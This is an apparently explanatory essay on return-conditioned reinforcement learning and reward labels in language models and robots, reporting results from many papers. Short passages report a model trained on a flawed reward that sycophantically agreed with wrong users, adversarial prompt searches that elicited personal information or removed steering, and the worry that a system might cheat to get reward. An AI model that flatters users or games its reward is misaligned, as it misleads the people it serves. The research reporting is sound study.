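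The team also tested this with a simulated point moving on a plane with a goal in the centre, using 100 episodes of a random walk that drifted towards the top right. When the reward increased gradually towards the goal, return-conditioned policies did well, though not as well as implicit Q-learning. They struggled when only the goal gave a reward. When a ring of negative reward surrounded the goal, they failed to earn any positive return, because a random walk that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring than at the goal. The three datasets contained the same movements and differed only in their reward labels, so the labels caused the difference in results.

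Return-conditioned policies did better than value-based methods when the data were good but scarce. The Decision Transformer beat the value-based methods when trained on only 25 human demonstrations of a robot hand turning a pen. The value-based methods recovered when trained on 5,000 expert episodes.

### Joining parts of different episodes

Stitching, which means combining good parts of mediocre episodes, would make up for a shortage of good ones. The Decision Transformer did this in Chen and colleagues' test on a network of 20 points, but return-conditioned training cannot stitch in some simple games.

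In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, some players start in room A, and half of them go to room C, where they always choose an action that earns nothing. Other players start in room B, go to room C and choose an action that earns 1 point. The training data therefore includes both the move from A to C and the action that earns a point in C. But every episode from A returned 0, so a policy that starts in A has no data for a request of 1. If the user asks for 0 instead, the policy goes to C half the time, then chooses the action that earns nothing because its remaining target is still 0. To earn the point, it would need its target raised from 0 to 1 on reaching C, but the usual method only subtracts rewards already received, which leaves the target at 0.

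In practice, the network might avoid this problem by generalizing. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this in a simulated 2D plane with a wall. In the easier dataset, some episodes went from the start to the top of the plane, and others went from the left side to the goal. The plain RvS network solved the task almost as well as value-based methods. It copied the usual movement from the start, which happened to bring it to places where the data showed a route to the goal. The Decision Transformer failed completely because its input includes the earlier part of the episode, and every recorded episode with that beginning continued to the top.

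The team then added episodes that went right from the start, which made the useful movement less common, and the plain network failed too. It had succeeded earlier because it copied common behaviour when given an unfamiliar target, and the target itself had contributed little.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Free from Bellman Completeness*, give an even smaller example. A player makes two moves, and each time can either rest, for 0 points, or collect, for 1 point. The records contain two episodes:

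- rest, then collect: return 1
- collect, then rest: return 1

The best possible return is 2, and both records show that collecting earns a point. But every first move is labeled 1, and half of those moves are rests. Zhou and colleagues assume that a network given a target it wasn't trained on responds with a mixture of what it learned for other targets in the same state. Under this assumption, a network asked for 2 behaves as if asked for 1 and rests on the first move half the time.

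The result depends on this assumption. On the second move, label 1 goes with collecting and label 0 with resting. A network that learned from this that a higher number means "collect", and applied the same rule to the first move, would earn the full 2 points. Its training loss could be as low as the counterexample network's, so the data alone don't determine which behaviour results.

Another of their examples rules out any such lucky generalization, at least for networks without memory of earlier steps. It uses two different games with the same single state and two moves, left (L) or right (R):

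| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Points for L and R on move 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Points for L and R on move 2 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Recorded episodes | L, L and R, R | L, R and R, L |
| Labelled examples for move 1 | (1, L), (1, R) | (1, L), (1, R) |
| Labelled examples for move 2 | (1, L), (0, R) | (1, L), (0, R) |
| Best play | R, L | L, L |

The two games produce identical labelled examples, so the network learns the same policy for both. When asked for the best possible return, 2, it must choose the wrong first move at least half the time in one of them. The recorded rewards would distinguish the games, but labelling each step with its return-to-go and training on the steps separately discards that information.

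The same team's results are favourable when the data contains good returns. In a simulated maze whose data included the best route, return-conditioned networks of various sizes averaged between 90 and 113 points, while conservative Q-learning with networks of the same sizes averaged between 12 and 38. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method has to represent. The return-conditioned network only needs to represent a good policy, whereas Q-learning must also be able to represent every intermediate value estimate.

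### How closely policies follow the request

A policy may ignore the target even when the data contain it. In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) tracked the remaining target of a Decision Transformer that controlled a four-legged robot. The remaining target should have ended near zero, but for every initial request it fell almost in a straight line to far below zero, because the robot kept collecting reward at about the same rate after reaching the requested total.

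The team looked for a cause in the transformer's attention scores, the weights it gives to different tokens. The first layer gave most of the weight to states and little to the return tokens. A small weight doesn't prove that a token has little influence, since the network can compensate in other ways. The team got stronger evidence by changing the architecture.

The Return-Aligned Decision Transformer (RADT) keeps the returns in a separate sequence. One added component gives every state and action a weighted mixture of the current and earlier returns. The weights are shared among the returns alone and sum to 1, so states cannot take weight away from them. A second component uses each step's return to rescale and shift the numbers that represent that step's state and action.

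Tanaka and colleagues then tested seven evenly spaced targets, with the bottom 5% of recorded returns set to 0 and the top 5% to 100. The table shows the average distance between the target and the achieved return for some of their tasks:

| Task and data | Decision Transformer | RADT |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, training history | 23.2 | 3.5 |
| HalfCheetah, training history | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| Hopper, mediocre policy | 16.3 | 6.5 |
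| HalfCheetah, mediocre policy | 36.9 | 36.3 |
| Breakout | 21.8 | 11.9 |
| Qbert | 184.1 | 40.7 |

A policy that ignored the target and always earned 50 would have an error of 28.6. The Decision Transformer is better than that on most of these tasks, but it is worse on Qbert and on HalfCheetah with data from a mediocre policy. RADT has the same trouble on the latter. The targets are evenly spaced, but most recorded returns lie close together, so several targets fall where there are few examples. Across all the tasks, RADT reduced the error by 44.6% for the robots and 65.5% for Atari. (The paper's introduction gives 54.9% and 34.4%, which are close to the shares of the error that remained.)

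### Whether earlier return tokens matter

*Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* argues that once the network has the latest return-to-go, the earlier ones in its context are redundant. They add only information about past rewards, which don't indicate what return the user wants from now on. Past rewards don't help the network estimate the present state either, because in the standard theory of decisions with incomplete information, past observations and actions already contain everything needed for that estimate.

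Hiding the earlier return tokens from the Decision Transformer changed its scores on nine walking datasets by between −0.7 and +1.5 points, which supports the claim that those tokens are unnecessary. The paper's full redesign also removes the latest return from the sequence and uses it to rescale the network's output just before the action is chosen. This raised the score on one Hopper dataset from 68.3 to 99.4, with smaller gains elsewhere. Since hiding the earlier tokens had little effect, most of the improvement must come from the new way of feeding in the latest return. The paper reports only how high the policies scored, so it doesn't show whether they would score low when asked for a low return.

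Tanaka and colleagues' tests of their two components partly agree with the decoupling paper. For the four-legged robot, the component that uses only the return at the same step reduced the error to 19% of the Decision Transformer's, and adding the other component reduced it to 15%. On Pong, the same-step component alone reduced the error only to 91% of the Decision Transformer's, and the two together reduced it to 51%. The decoupling paper allows for such exceptions, noting that past rewards can help a network learn when nearly identical images lead to very different rewards.

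### Using a critic to enforce the order of requests

Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, add a training penalty for a specific kind of disobedience. A higher request should lead to an action that is at least as good. To check this, their method, Q-Align DT, shifts the requested return by a random amount δ and compares the actions chosen before and after. A critic estimates the value Q of each action. If the request went up but the value went down, or the reverse, the loss increases by

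| Q(s, action for g + δ) − Q(s, action for g) |

The penalty is zero if the order is already right. It enforces only the order, so the policy still has to learn from the recorded actions how much return each number stands for. Because the shifted requests don't have to appear in the data, training now partly constrains how the policy responds to unseen returns.

Yang and Zhang tested targets spread evenly over D4RL's whole range of returns, including many well above what a mediocre policy would earn. They measured error as the root-mean-square difference between the requested and achieved scores. Averaged over nine walking datasets, the error was 9.0 for Q-Align DT, 18.6 for RADT and 21.4 for the Decision Transformer, though RADT was more accurate than Q-Align DT on two of the three Hopper datasets.

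A policy can miss its target because it ignores the request or because it cannot fulfil it, and these errors combine the two. On HalfCheetah with mediocre data, the Decision Transformer's best score is about 43. If the targets run from 0 to 100, a policy that always scored 43 would have an error of about 30, while one that matched every target up to 43 and scored 43 on higher ones would have an error of 25. The Decision Transformer's measured error was 29.2, so it largely ignored the request. Q-Align DT can reach about 65 on the same data. Its measured error was 12.4, close to the 11.8 it would have if it matched every target up to that limit.

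The distinction also helps reconcile the earlier findings about HalfCheetah. With data from a policy's whole training history, Chen and colleagues reported a near-perfect match, and Tanaka and colleagues measured a small error within the range of the data. Yang and Zhang measured a large error of 30.9, but a policy that matched requests only up to its best score of about 37 would have an error of 29. The Decision Transformer may well match requests within the range of varied data and level off above that range.

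Some other methods use a critic to push the policy directly towards high-value actions. Two of these, QT and QCS, had larger average errors than the Decision Transformer (34.2 and 32.8), although they scored much higher when asked for high returns. On one Walker dataset with expert play, QT's error was 63.7. A policy that always earned QT's best score there, whatever the request, would have an error of about 69, so the critic had made the return-conditioned policy behave almost like one that simply maximizes return.

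Yang and Zhang prove that Q-Align DT also approaches maximization. As the requested return goes to infinity, the policy chooses the action with the highest estimated value, provided the data cover all possible actions. This makes its response to extreme requests more predictable, but the policy then depends on the critic's estimates, including any that are too high.

Within the normal range, HalfCheetah ran faster when the requested return was higher and more cautiously when it was lower. The team then used the same policy, without further training, on a task that required running at a given speed, converting each speed into a requested return by linear interpolation. The policy scored −142, where 0 is best, compared with −765 for the Decision Transformer. A method trained on the speed task itself, and given short expert demonstrations, scored −39.

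### Choosing a target the data can support

Researchers often choose the target by trial and error. For the plain network, Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried targets of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 times the highest recorded return and reported the best result. Choosing a target this way requires running the policy in the real environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

The model can instead propose its own target. Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained a single model on dozens of Atari games, where no fixed number would suit every game. At each step, the model predicts how likely each return is from the present situation. The program then favours high returns by drawing the target from

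P(target = R) ∝ P(R | situation) · exp(κ (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low))

where R_low and R_high are the ends of the range of returns and κ is 10. At the entrance of the small game, this would request 8 more than 99% of the time. It would never request 20, because the first factor would be zero. After a wrong turn into the hall, it would usually request 4, the most anyone earned from there. The method therefore avoids most unseen returns, as long as the predictions are accurate.

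The formula does not protect against luck. In the earlier choice between a certain 5 points and a 10% chance of 10, it would set the requested return to 10 about 94% of the time, and the policy would then take the gamble.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* Their method estimates the best return that the data support from the current state and uses that as the target, instead of subtracting rewards from a number fixed at the start. They prove that this improves on standard return conditioning.

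The game of resting and collecting shows how the new rule helps. The best recorded return at the start is 1, so the policy collects on the first move half the time. When it does, ordinary subtraction would lower the target to 0 and the policy would rest on the second move. The new rule sets the target to 1 again, because a past player earned a point on the second move, so the policy collects again. This raises its average from 1 point to 1.5. The policy still rests on the first move half the time, because both first moves have the same label.

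Changing the labels can fix that remaining error. Zhou and colleagues cite several methods that replace recorded returns with higher estimates. If the estimated value of the second move is 1 point, the first "collect" gets the label 1 + 1 = 2, and the first "rest" keeps the label 0 + 1 = 1. The label 2 now occurs in the data, and a request for it always leads to collecting. However, the method again depends on estimated values.

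Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, handle excessive requests by adding them to the training data. They take the episodes with the highest returns, raise their return labels above any recorded return, and train the network to predict the same actions. In the small game, the network would learn to go right for 12 or 20 as well as for 8. They also give high-return episodes more weight in training. The policy doesn't get better than its best examples, but an excessive request no longer leads to arbitrary behaviour. The plain RvS network needed this protection more than the Decision Transformer did, because the Decision Transformer's performance was less sensitive to excessive targets.

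Zhou and colleagues generate the missing episodes. They train one model of the environment and another of how past players behaved, then simulate episodes by having the second model act in the first. They keep only the simulated episodes whose predicted return exceeds the highest in the data, and train a return-conditioned policy on those.

They tested this in a maze where half the recorded episodes reached the goal by a detour and the other half followed the start of a shorter route without finishing it. The best recorded return was 71.8. The Decision Transformer averaged 57.2. The new method averaged 91.5, so it had joined the two parts of the shorter route. In three robot-arm tasks whose data never showed both stages together, the Decision Transformer never succeeded, and the new method succeeded between 48% and 68% of the time. On two of those tasks, much of the new method's success came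 from copying past behaviour, since plain cloning succeeded 38% and 61% of the time.

The method needs an accurate model of the environment, because selecting the highest predicted returns also selects the model's largest overestimates. Zhou and colleagues leave environments with random outcomes as an open problem. In such environments, the program could fill its training data with simulated episodes that did well only by luck.

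## Reward labels in language models and robot policies

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and an episode is a complete answer. The finished answer receives a score, which serves as the return. The score may come from a person, a program or a reward model, a learned function that scores outputs in place of a human judge.

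To train a return-conditioned language model, developers score a collection of passages or answers, write each score into the text beside the passage, and train the model to predict the next token as usual. In use, they write the top score into the prompt. For example:

> Explain why the sky is blue. Score of the answer, out of 5: 5. Answer:

The training data would also contain prompts with a 2 in that place, followed by answers that earned 2. The label can also be a new token that the developers add to the vocabulary to mean "good", or a phrase such as "a helpful answer". The whole reward arrives at the end, so the program has nothing to subtract along the way and the return-to-go is the same at every token. One label therefore covers the whole answer.

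### What changes when the actions are words

Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text, so the transitions are deterministic, as Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*. If the model repeated a high-scoring answer and the scorer was consistent, the answer would earn the same score again, unlike the gamble that yields 10 one time in ten. The outcome can depend on chance when raters are inconsistent, or when an episode includes a user's replies or the output of outside software.

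Deterministic transitions don't solve the problem of the prize and the frog, in which a model copied an expert who knew where the prize was. People who write accurate text often know or look up facts that the model lacks. If most passages labelled "accurate" give exact dates, a model that receives this label will tend to give an exact date even if it hasn't learned the right one.

Recorded answers form a tree, because two answers that begin differently can never become the same text. Q-learning's ability to join parts of different episodes should therefore matter less, and Sodhi and colleagues expected return conditioning to do about as well as Q-learning. The data must still contain good answers to similar prompts, but developers can often get these by sampling many answers from the model.

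Sodhi and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on three sets of conversations, such as customer-service chats. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it was close enough in meaning to what the human agent had written, and 0 otherwise. Return labels and fine-tuning on only the successful answers both raised average reward by 1.5% to 5% over ordinary training.

### Labels in pretraining

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) added labels during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. A scoring program rated every sentence or line of code, and the researchers placed a "good" token in front of it if the score reached a threshold and a "bad" token if it didn't. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. The three tasks were avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal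 information such as email addresses, and following Python's style guide.

With the "good" token in the prompt, the average toxicity score of the generated text was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for an ordinary model. Bayes' rule limits the effect. If 95% of sentences in a given context are good, the token can make any sentence at most about 5% more likely. The token works almost entirely by removing bad sentences, and it does not steer the model toward unusually good ones.

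Filtering, or discarding low-scoring documents before training, was also good at preventing unwanted text. But on the personal-information and code tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method, as measured by how closely the model's predictions matched GPT-3's. A labelled model can still learn grammar and facts from bad passages. Weighting sentences by the exponential of their reward produced only slightly less unwanted text than ordinary training and clearly reduced ability. On a test of writing correct programs, however, filtering and reward weighting did as well as labelling or better. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), suggests that labelled models moved away from GPT-3's predictions partly because ordinary text has no label tokens and so differs from their training text.

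Labels worked better when they were present from the start. On the personal-information task, the final score was 0.0013 for the model with labels throughout, 0.0018 for a model that received feedback only in the last half of training, and 0.0023 for one that received it only in the last tenth. Korbak and colleagues also had another language model write prompts designed to elicit bad text, improving them over ten rounds. The model with labels throughout took all ten rounds to produce as much personal information as a fine-tuned model did after one. Its scores were still rising at the end, so the labels made attacks harder but did not prevent them.

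These models were tiny by current standards, but researchers have continued to use the method. Korbak and colleagues cite good results on toxicity from Google's PaLM 2 (2023), which had label tokens in only a fraction of its pretraining data. A drawback of the two-token design is that developers must decide what counts as good before an expensive training run. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with 844 labels that describe what a passage contains, without rating it. Each label can be on, off or unspecified. The labels come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into recognizable features.

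Castillo and colleagues use a simple formula to explain how a label competes with the surrounding text. If f is the kind of source, such as an encyclopedia or a forum, an ordinary model's prediction is

p(next token | text) = Σ_f p(next token | text, f) · p(f | text)

The model infers f from the text so far, so anyone who writes part of that text can change the inference. A labelled model receives f directly, but it learns to use the label only to the extent that the label predicts something the earlier text does not. This helps explain why several return-conditioned networks in earlier experiments made little use of the requested reward. To make the label more useful, the team spliced segments of the training text so that earlier segments predicted later ones less well.

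Their model, Mancelle-3B, also receives the labels through a separate network that the text cannot alter. In tests with 50 concepts, an attacking program searched for text that would make the model drop the requested concept. Mancelle-3B kept 92% of its original concept score. A model of similar size, fine-tuned to follow the same kind of labels inside its prompt, kept 73%. Two models with far more pretraining, steered by plain instructions, kept 26% and 19%.

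When the attacker could optimize the numerical inputs directly, the figures were 81% for Mancelle-3B and between 33% and 42% for models that had learned to follow labels or instructions in the prompt. Attacks that directly changed the network's internal signals still removed much of the steering. Producing the labels also takes a lot of computing. Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling enough text to avoid repetition would take about half as much computing as pretraining. They instead repeated a smaller dataset almost ten times, which they blame for a slightly lower score on general knowledge (35.0% against 38.6% for the similar-sized model).

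### Bins, attributes and numbers

Other researchers added labels after pretraining. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, used a repeated procedure much like upside-down reinforcement learning:

1. The model continues a set of prompts, and a program scores the results and adds them to a pool.
2. The program sorts the pool by score and divides it into five equal bins, each with its own token.
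3. The model trains on examples from every bin with the matching token, while a penalty discourages departures from the original model's predictions.
4. The model continues the prompts again with the top bin's token, and the process repeats.

Bins are relative labels. The top bin always holds a fifth of the pool, so the pool always contains examples of it, and the reward needed to enter it rises as better text is added. But the ranking covers all prompts together. If no answer to a particular kind of prompt has ever reached the top fifth, asking for the top bin on such a prompt still asks for a return that the model has not seen there.

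The team tested Quark on GPT-2 with 10,000 harmless prompts and 25 continuations of each. The original model wrote at least one toxic continuation for 52.0% of the prompts, Quark for 3.5%, and a model trained with PPO for 4.4%. Quark's text also stayed closer to the original model's in fluency than PPO's did. The same commercial toxicity detector supplied the training reward and the test score, so human ratings are a useful check. On these prompts, people rated Quark's text as less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and as more toxic in 7%. When they compared Quark with PPO, they rated each as less toxic in 12% of comparisons.

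SteerLM, which Nvidia researchers introduced in 2023, uses several scores at once. People rate answers for attributes such as quality, humour and helpfulness. A model learns to predict these ratings and labels a larger collection of answers, on which the main language model then trains. In *HelpSteer* (2023), each rating runs from 0 to 4, and a model with 13 billion parameters labelled the training data for one with 70 billion.

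A user can therefore ask for a helpful answer without humour. But nine attributes with five levels each allow almost two million combinations, so most of them will be rare or missing in any dataset. *HelpSteer2* (2024) notes another weakness, which is that nothing in the original training explicitly makes the answers match the requested attributes. Its revised version, SteerLM 2.0, samples several answers and trains the model towards the distribution that the rating model implies. By Bayes' rule, this is

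P(answer | prompt, ratings) ∝ P(answer | prompt) · P(ratings | prompt, answer)

This is the formula for a perfectly trained return-conditioned policy, except that a separate model supplies the last factor. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), a version of SteerLM moved far from its starting model and had very high perplexity, a sign of unnatural text. Feedback in words kept the model much closer to its starting point. These results may not apply to the original SteerLM, which got its ratings and training answers differently.

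Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, wrote the reward model's score into the prompt as an ordinary decimal number. They rescaled the scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 100,000 answers. Most scores lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but requesting an unseen score of 5.0 worked better.

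Requests for low reward had less predictable effects. When a user asked how to manage time better, the model gave a list of advice at a requested reward of 5.0. At 0 it asked what the user needed to do, and at −5.0 it produced a garbled request for Python code. As in the small game, a low requested reward doesn't determine which kind of bad result the model produces.

On 160 test prompts, GPT-4 gave the score-conditioned model an average of 7.06, the PPO model 7.02 and the model before either kind of training 6.45. Training only on high-scoring answers lowered the average to 6.05, and weighting answers by reward lowered it to 5.62. Human judges also ranked the score-conditioned and PPO models about equally. Hu and colleagues asked the judges to consider content, clarity and friendliness but not truth, so the results don't show whether requesting a high score made answers more accurate.

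### Feedback in words

A newly added token has no meaning until the model is trained on it. When Korbak and colleagues added their two tokens to an already trained model, they set each token's initial vector to the average of all the other tokens' vectors, plus a little noise. Words such as "good" or "unhelpful" already have associations from pretraining, and for numbers the model has at least learned their order. The small networks in robot simulations had no such prior knowledge, so they had to learn from scratch what a request for 20 meant.

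In *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) placed two answers to the same question in one training example, each after a verbal judgment. An example might contain a question, the words "a bad answer is", the worse answer, the words "a good answer is", and then the better answer. The model learns to predict the answers but not the judgments. To stop it from copying the first answer into the second, they hid up to 5% of the earlier tokens. In use, the only judgment in the prompt is the positive one.

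"Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback" fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters and asked 75 people to compare its output with that of other methods. For summaries, the judges preferred Chain of Hindsight in 45.3% of comparisons with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and preferred the latter in 30.8%. Against a model with a single feedback label before each answer, the figures were 42.3% and 29.6%. Chain of Hindsight did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning in small models and better in large ones, as one would expect if it depends on what a model already understands.

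The direct evidence for richer wording is weaker. When Liu and colleagues replaced the longer phrases with plain good-or-bad feedback, judges found no difference in 74.3% of comparisons, preferred the longer phrases in 15.1% and the plain ones in 10.6%. Even the plain version used meaningful words, so the comparison doesn't test words against a bare scalar.

None of these methods became the usual way to train a chatbot. Castillo and colleagues describe a current practice in which developers mostly fine-tune on good examples and then use reinforcement learning or direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. One early argument for reward labels was that training with them took less computing. Hu and colleagues needed about 9% of the computing resources that PPO did. GRPO later weakened this argument by removing PPO's separate value network. Recent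 work therefore mostly uses reward labels as one part of a larger training process.

### Reward tokens within reinforcement learning

GRPO makes several attempts at the same task and compares them. If attempt j earns reward R_j, its advantage is

A_j = (R_j − group average) / (group standard deviation)

plus a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the program learns nothing from that group. Fine-tuning on perfect examples can make this common by making the attempts nearly identical.

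In *RC-GRPO*, Zhong, Zhai and colleagues (2026) use reward tokens to restore variety among a model's attempts. They first fine-tune the model on a mixture of successful and failed attempts, with a "high reward" or "low reward" token in each prompt. Then, during reinforcement learning, the program draws one of the two tokens at random for each attempt in a group. The reward still depends only on whether the attempt succeeds. After training, users always ask for high reward.

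Suppose that a model succeeds 98% of the time and makes eight attempts per task. All eight will succeed in about 85% of groups. If half the attempts instead receive the low-reward token, and those succeed only 20% of the time, fewer than 2% of groups will have identical results. Zhong and colleagues prove that with G attempts per group, the average variance within a group is at least

((G − 1) / G) · p(1 − p) · ε²

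where p is the probability of drawing the high-reward token and ε is the difference in average reward between the two tokens.

But besides variety, the model needs both successes and failures under the *same* token to learn how to improve, and the proof does not guarantee these. If the high-reward token always led to success and the low-reward token always led to failure, every high-reward attempt in a group would have the same positive advantage. Multiplying by a constant leaves the average policy gradient at zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't change it.

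The experiments used tasks in which a model must call several software tools in the right order over a conversation. The table shows the success rates of two open models:

| Fine-tuning data | Reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 11.25% | 0% |
| Successes only | GRPO | 48.75% | 35.00% |
| Successes only | With reward tokens | 46.25% | 35.00% |
| Labelled successes and failures | GRPO | 73.75% | 46.25% |
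| Labelled successes and failures | With reward tokens | 85.00% | 48.75% |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on labelled successes and failures, which raised Qwen's score by 25 percentage points even with ordinary GRPO. Using reward tokens during reinforcement learning added another 11.25 points for Qwen (nine of the 80 test tasks) and 2.5 points for Llama (two tasks). Claude Opus 4.5, the best of five commercial models, scored 61.25%, but it had not been trained on this benchmark.

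Zhong and colleagues also measured the gap between the highest and lowest advantage in each group late in Qwen's training. It was 3.58 with reward tokens and 3.46 without them, and both runs followed the same labelled fine-tuning. The difference is so small that variety probably does not explain the whole gain. The policy with reward tokens became less random as it improved, so the tokens were not just adding noise.

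### Asking for a stronger evaluator than training had

A label in words can also describe the evaluator who gave the score. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) considers training with evaluators that have known flaws. Each training prompt describes the evaluator, so that the model can learn which behaviour goes with which flaw. When the model is used, the prompt describes a better evaluator that took no part in training. This can work only if the model generalises from the descriptions it saw in training to the new one.

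Their first experiment fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on political answers from four editorial positions: strongly progressive, moderately progressive, moderately conservative and strongly conservative. One model received a correct position label with each answer, a second received no labels, and a third received shuffled labels. The team then asked the models for unbiased answers to 1,350 new pairs of questions, with each pair covering one topic from opposite political sides.

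When the model was trained with correct labels, an automated judge rated 64.8% of its responses as even-handed, compared with 49.8% without labels and 49.4% with shuffled ones. Shuffled labels did not help, so extra words in the prompt were not enough to produce the gain. Before this training, however, the same instruction had produced even-handed answers 82.0% of the time. The model had already learned a usable sense of "unbiased" from pretraining and earlier fine-tuning, and correct labels preserved part of it when the model trained on biased answers. The judge and the training answers came from related Claude models, which may have affected the scores.

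The second experiment concerned *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Qwen2.5-7B judged a user's answers to one-digit additions and was trained with PPO on a deliberately flawed reward. If the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for pointing this out and *s* points for agreeing. The prompt stated the evaluator's suggestibility, *s*, which was between 0.5 and 1.5 in training and zero in the test.

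| Training | Wrongly agreed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

These are averages over nine runs for each kind of training. With correct labels, the model learned to respond strongly to the label in six runs and remained sycophantic in the other three.

The test label lay outside the training range, but correcting the user earned more than agreeing for every s below 1, so the model only had to continue a pattern that half of the range supported. In the political experiment, the training data included positions on either side of "unbiased". Harris and colleagues present both experiments as small proofs of concept. Neither tests the harder case, in which all the training evaluators miss the same kind of error and the model must act as if somebody would notice it.

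### Advantage labels for robots

Robot developers have revived the idea of labelling actions by their advantage instead of their return, which Kumar and colleagues tested in 2019. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model from the company Physical Intelligence and a training method called RECAP.

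The method first trains a critic to predict how long a task will take to finish. Each step costs 1 point, success costs nothing more, and failure carries a large penalty. The advantage of a stretch of actions is the reward collected during the stretch plus the critic's estimate at the end, minus its estimate at the start. For example, if the critic predicts 100 more steps, the robot acts for 50, and the critic then predicts another 40, the advantage is

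−50 + (−40) − (−100) = +10

The robot is 10 steps ahead of the earlier prediction. If the advantage exceeds a threshold for that task, the program adds the words "Advantage: positive" to the model's input. Otherwise, it adds "Advantage: negative". The model learns to predict the recorded actions under both labels, and when developers use the model, they ask for a positive advantage. When a person takes over to correct the robot, the program always labels the person's actions positive.

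With a binary label, nobody has to choose which number to request. Each part of an attempt also gets its own label, so a failed episode can still contain actions with positive labels. Good luck during the 50 steps would still raise the advantage, but luck later in the episode no longer affects the label.

The program sometimes omits the label during training, so the same network also learns the unlabelled policy π(a | o), where o is what the robot observes. Developers can then strengthen the request with an exponent β:

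π_new(a | o) ∝ π(a | o) · [π(a | o, positive) / π(a | o)]^β

With β = 1, the policy responds as it ordinarily would to a positive label. For a single decision with fixed labels, β = 2 has the same effect as two rounds of success conditioning, because the ratio is proportional to the action's chance of earning a positive label. Large values of β can push the robot towards extreme, aggressive movements, so Amin and colleagues mainly adjusted the threshold and kept β at 1.

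Pretraining used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The robot then practised particular tasks, and after each round the developers retrained the critic and the policy on all the data for that task. On two of the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, RECAP more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. Amin and colleagues report that advantage labels worked significantly better than a policy-gradient method using the same robot data.

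Human corrections are sometimes poor examples. In *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and three universities, even skilled operators hesitated or made awkward movements when they took over a humanoid robot with dexterous hands. Instead of automatically labeling corrections positive, ROVE uses a critic to score them along with the robot's own actions, and gives the positive label to the 30% of actions with the highest advantages. The critic also learns from videos of people doing the tasks, which show recoveries that are rare in the robot's own data.

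Over three rounds of practice, the robot's success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing marks from a whiteboard (seven more successes in 20 trials) and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster (nine more in 30). ROVE had a higher average success rate than the team's version of RECAP. It also beat a method that used the same critic to discard low-advantage actions and imitated the rest, which suggests that the negative examples were useful. Treating every human correction as a good example produced a hesitant robot that did worse than one trained on demonstrations alone.

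ROVE's critic is deliberately optimistic. It gives more weight to outcomes that were better than it predicted, because an ordinary critic would average good recoveries with clumsy ones. Its formula treats lucky and skilful recoveries the same, because both appear as better outcomes from the same state. Implicit Q-learning, an older method with a similar kind of optimism, first averages over what may follow each action and then favours the better actions. *ROVE* reports that its critic was competitive with implicit Q-learning in simulated mazes, but those mazes involve little chance, so they would not reveal this weakness.

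## Whether the requested reward is the policy's goal

Engineers call the number they feed to a return-conditioned policy its "target", which makes it easy to conclude that the policy aims at that number. But the word can mean at least four different things:

| Meaning | Definition | Example in the small game |
|---|---|---|
| Command | A number in the policy's input | The user enters 8 |
| Tracked outcome | A quantity that rises and falls with the command | The policy earns 8 when asked for 8, and 4 when asked for 4 |
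| Pursued outcome | A result that the policy would choose actions to bring about, even in new circumstances | Somebody moves the points to other boxes in plain view, and the policy takes the new route to 8 |
| Standing goal | A result that the policy favours whatever the command | The policy takes 8 points even when asked for 2 |

A user who wants a robot to run at a chosen speed only needs its actual speed to track the commanded one. Whether a system pursues an outcome or has a standing goal matters for the worry that it might cheat to get reward.

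### From input to goal

One argument that conditioning makes reward the goal has four premises:

1. The policy's behaviour depends on the requested return.
2. The return it achieves follows the return requested.
3. If a system's results follow a request, the system chooses its actions because they lead to the requested result.
4. The result for which a system chooses its actions is its goal.

It would follow that a policy has high reward as its goal whenever a user asks for high reward.

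Behaviour and achieved return followed the request in many of the earlier tests, including those by Chen and colleagues, but not in all. The Online Decision Transformer's Hopper policy largely stopped responding to requests after online training. In the gamble that gives 10 points one time in ten, a policy asked for 10 points gets 1 on average.

The premise that tracking implies choosing for the sake of the result is the weakest. A lookup table can track returns perfectly. In the small game it needs only seven entries:

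- entrance: 8 → right; 4 → left; 2 → left three times in four
- hall: 4 → large box; 2 → small box
- cellar: 9 → large box; 3 → small box

This table is enough to fulfil every request in the record, but it contains no information about what is in the boxes and no comparisons between outcomes.

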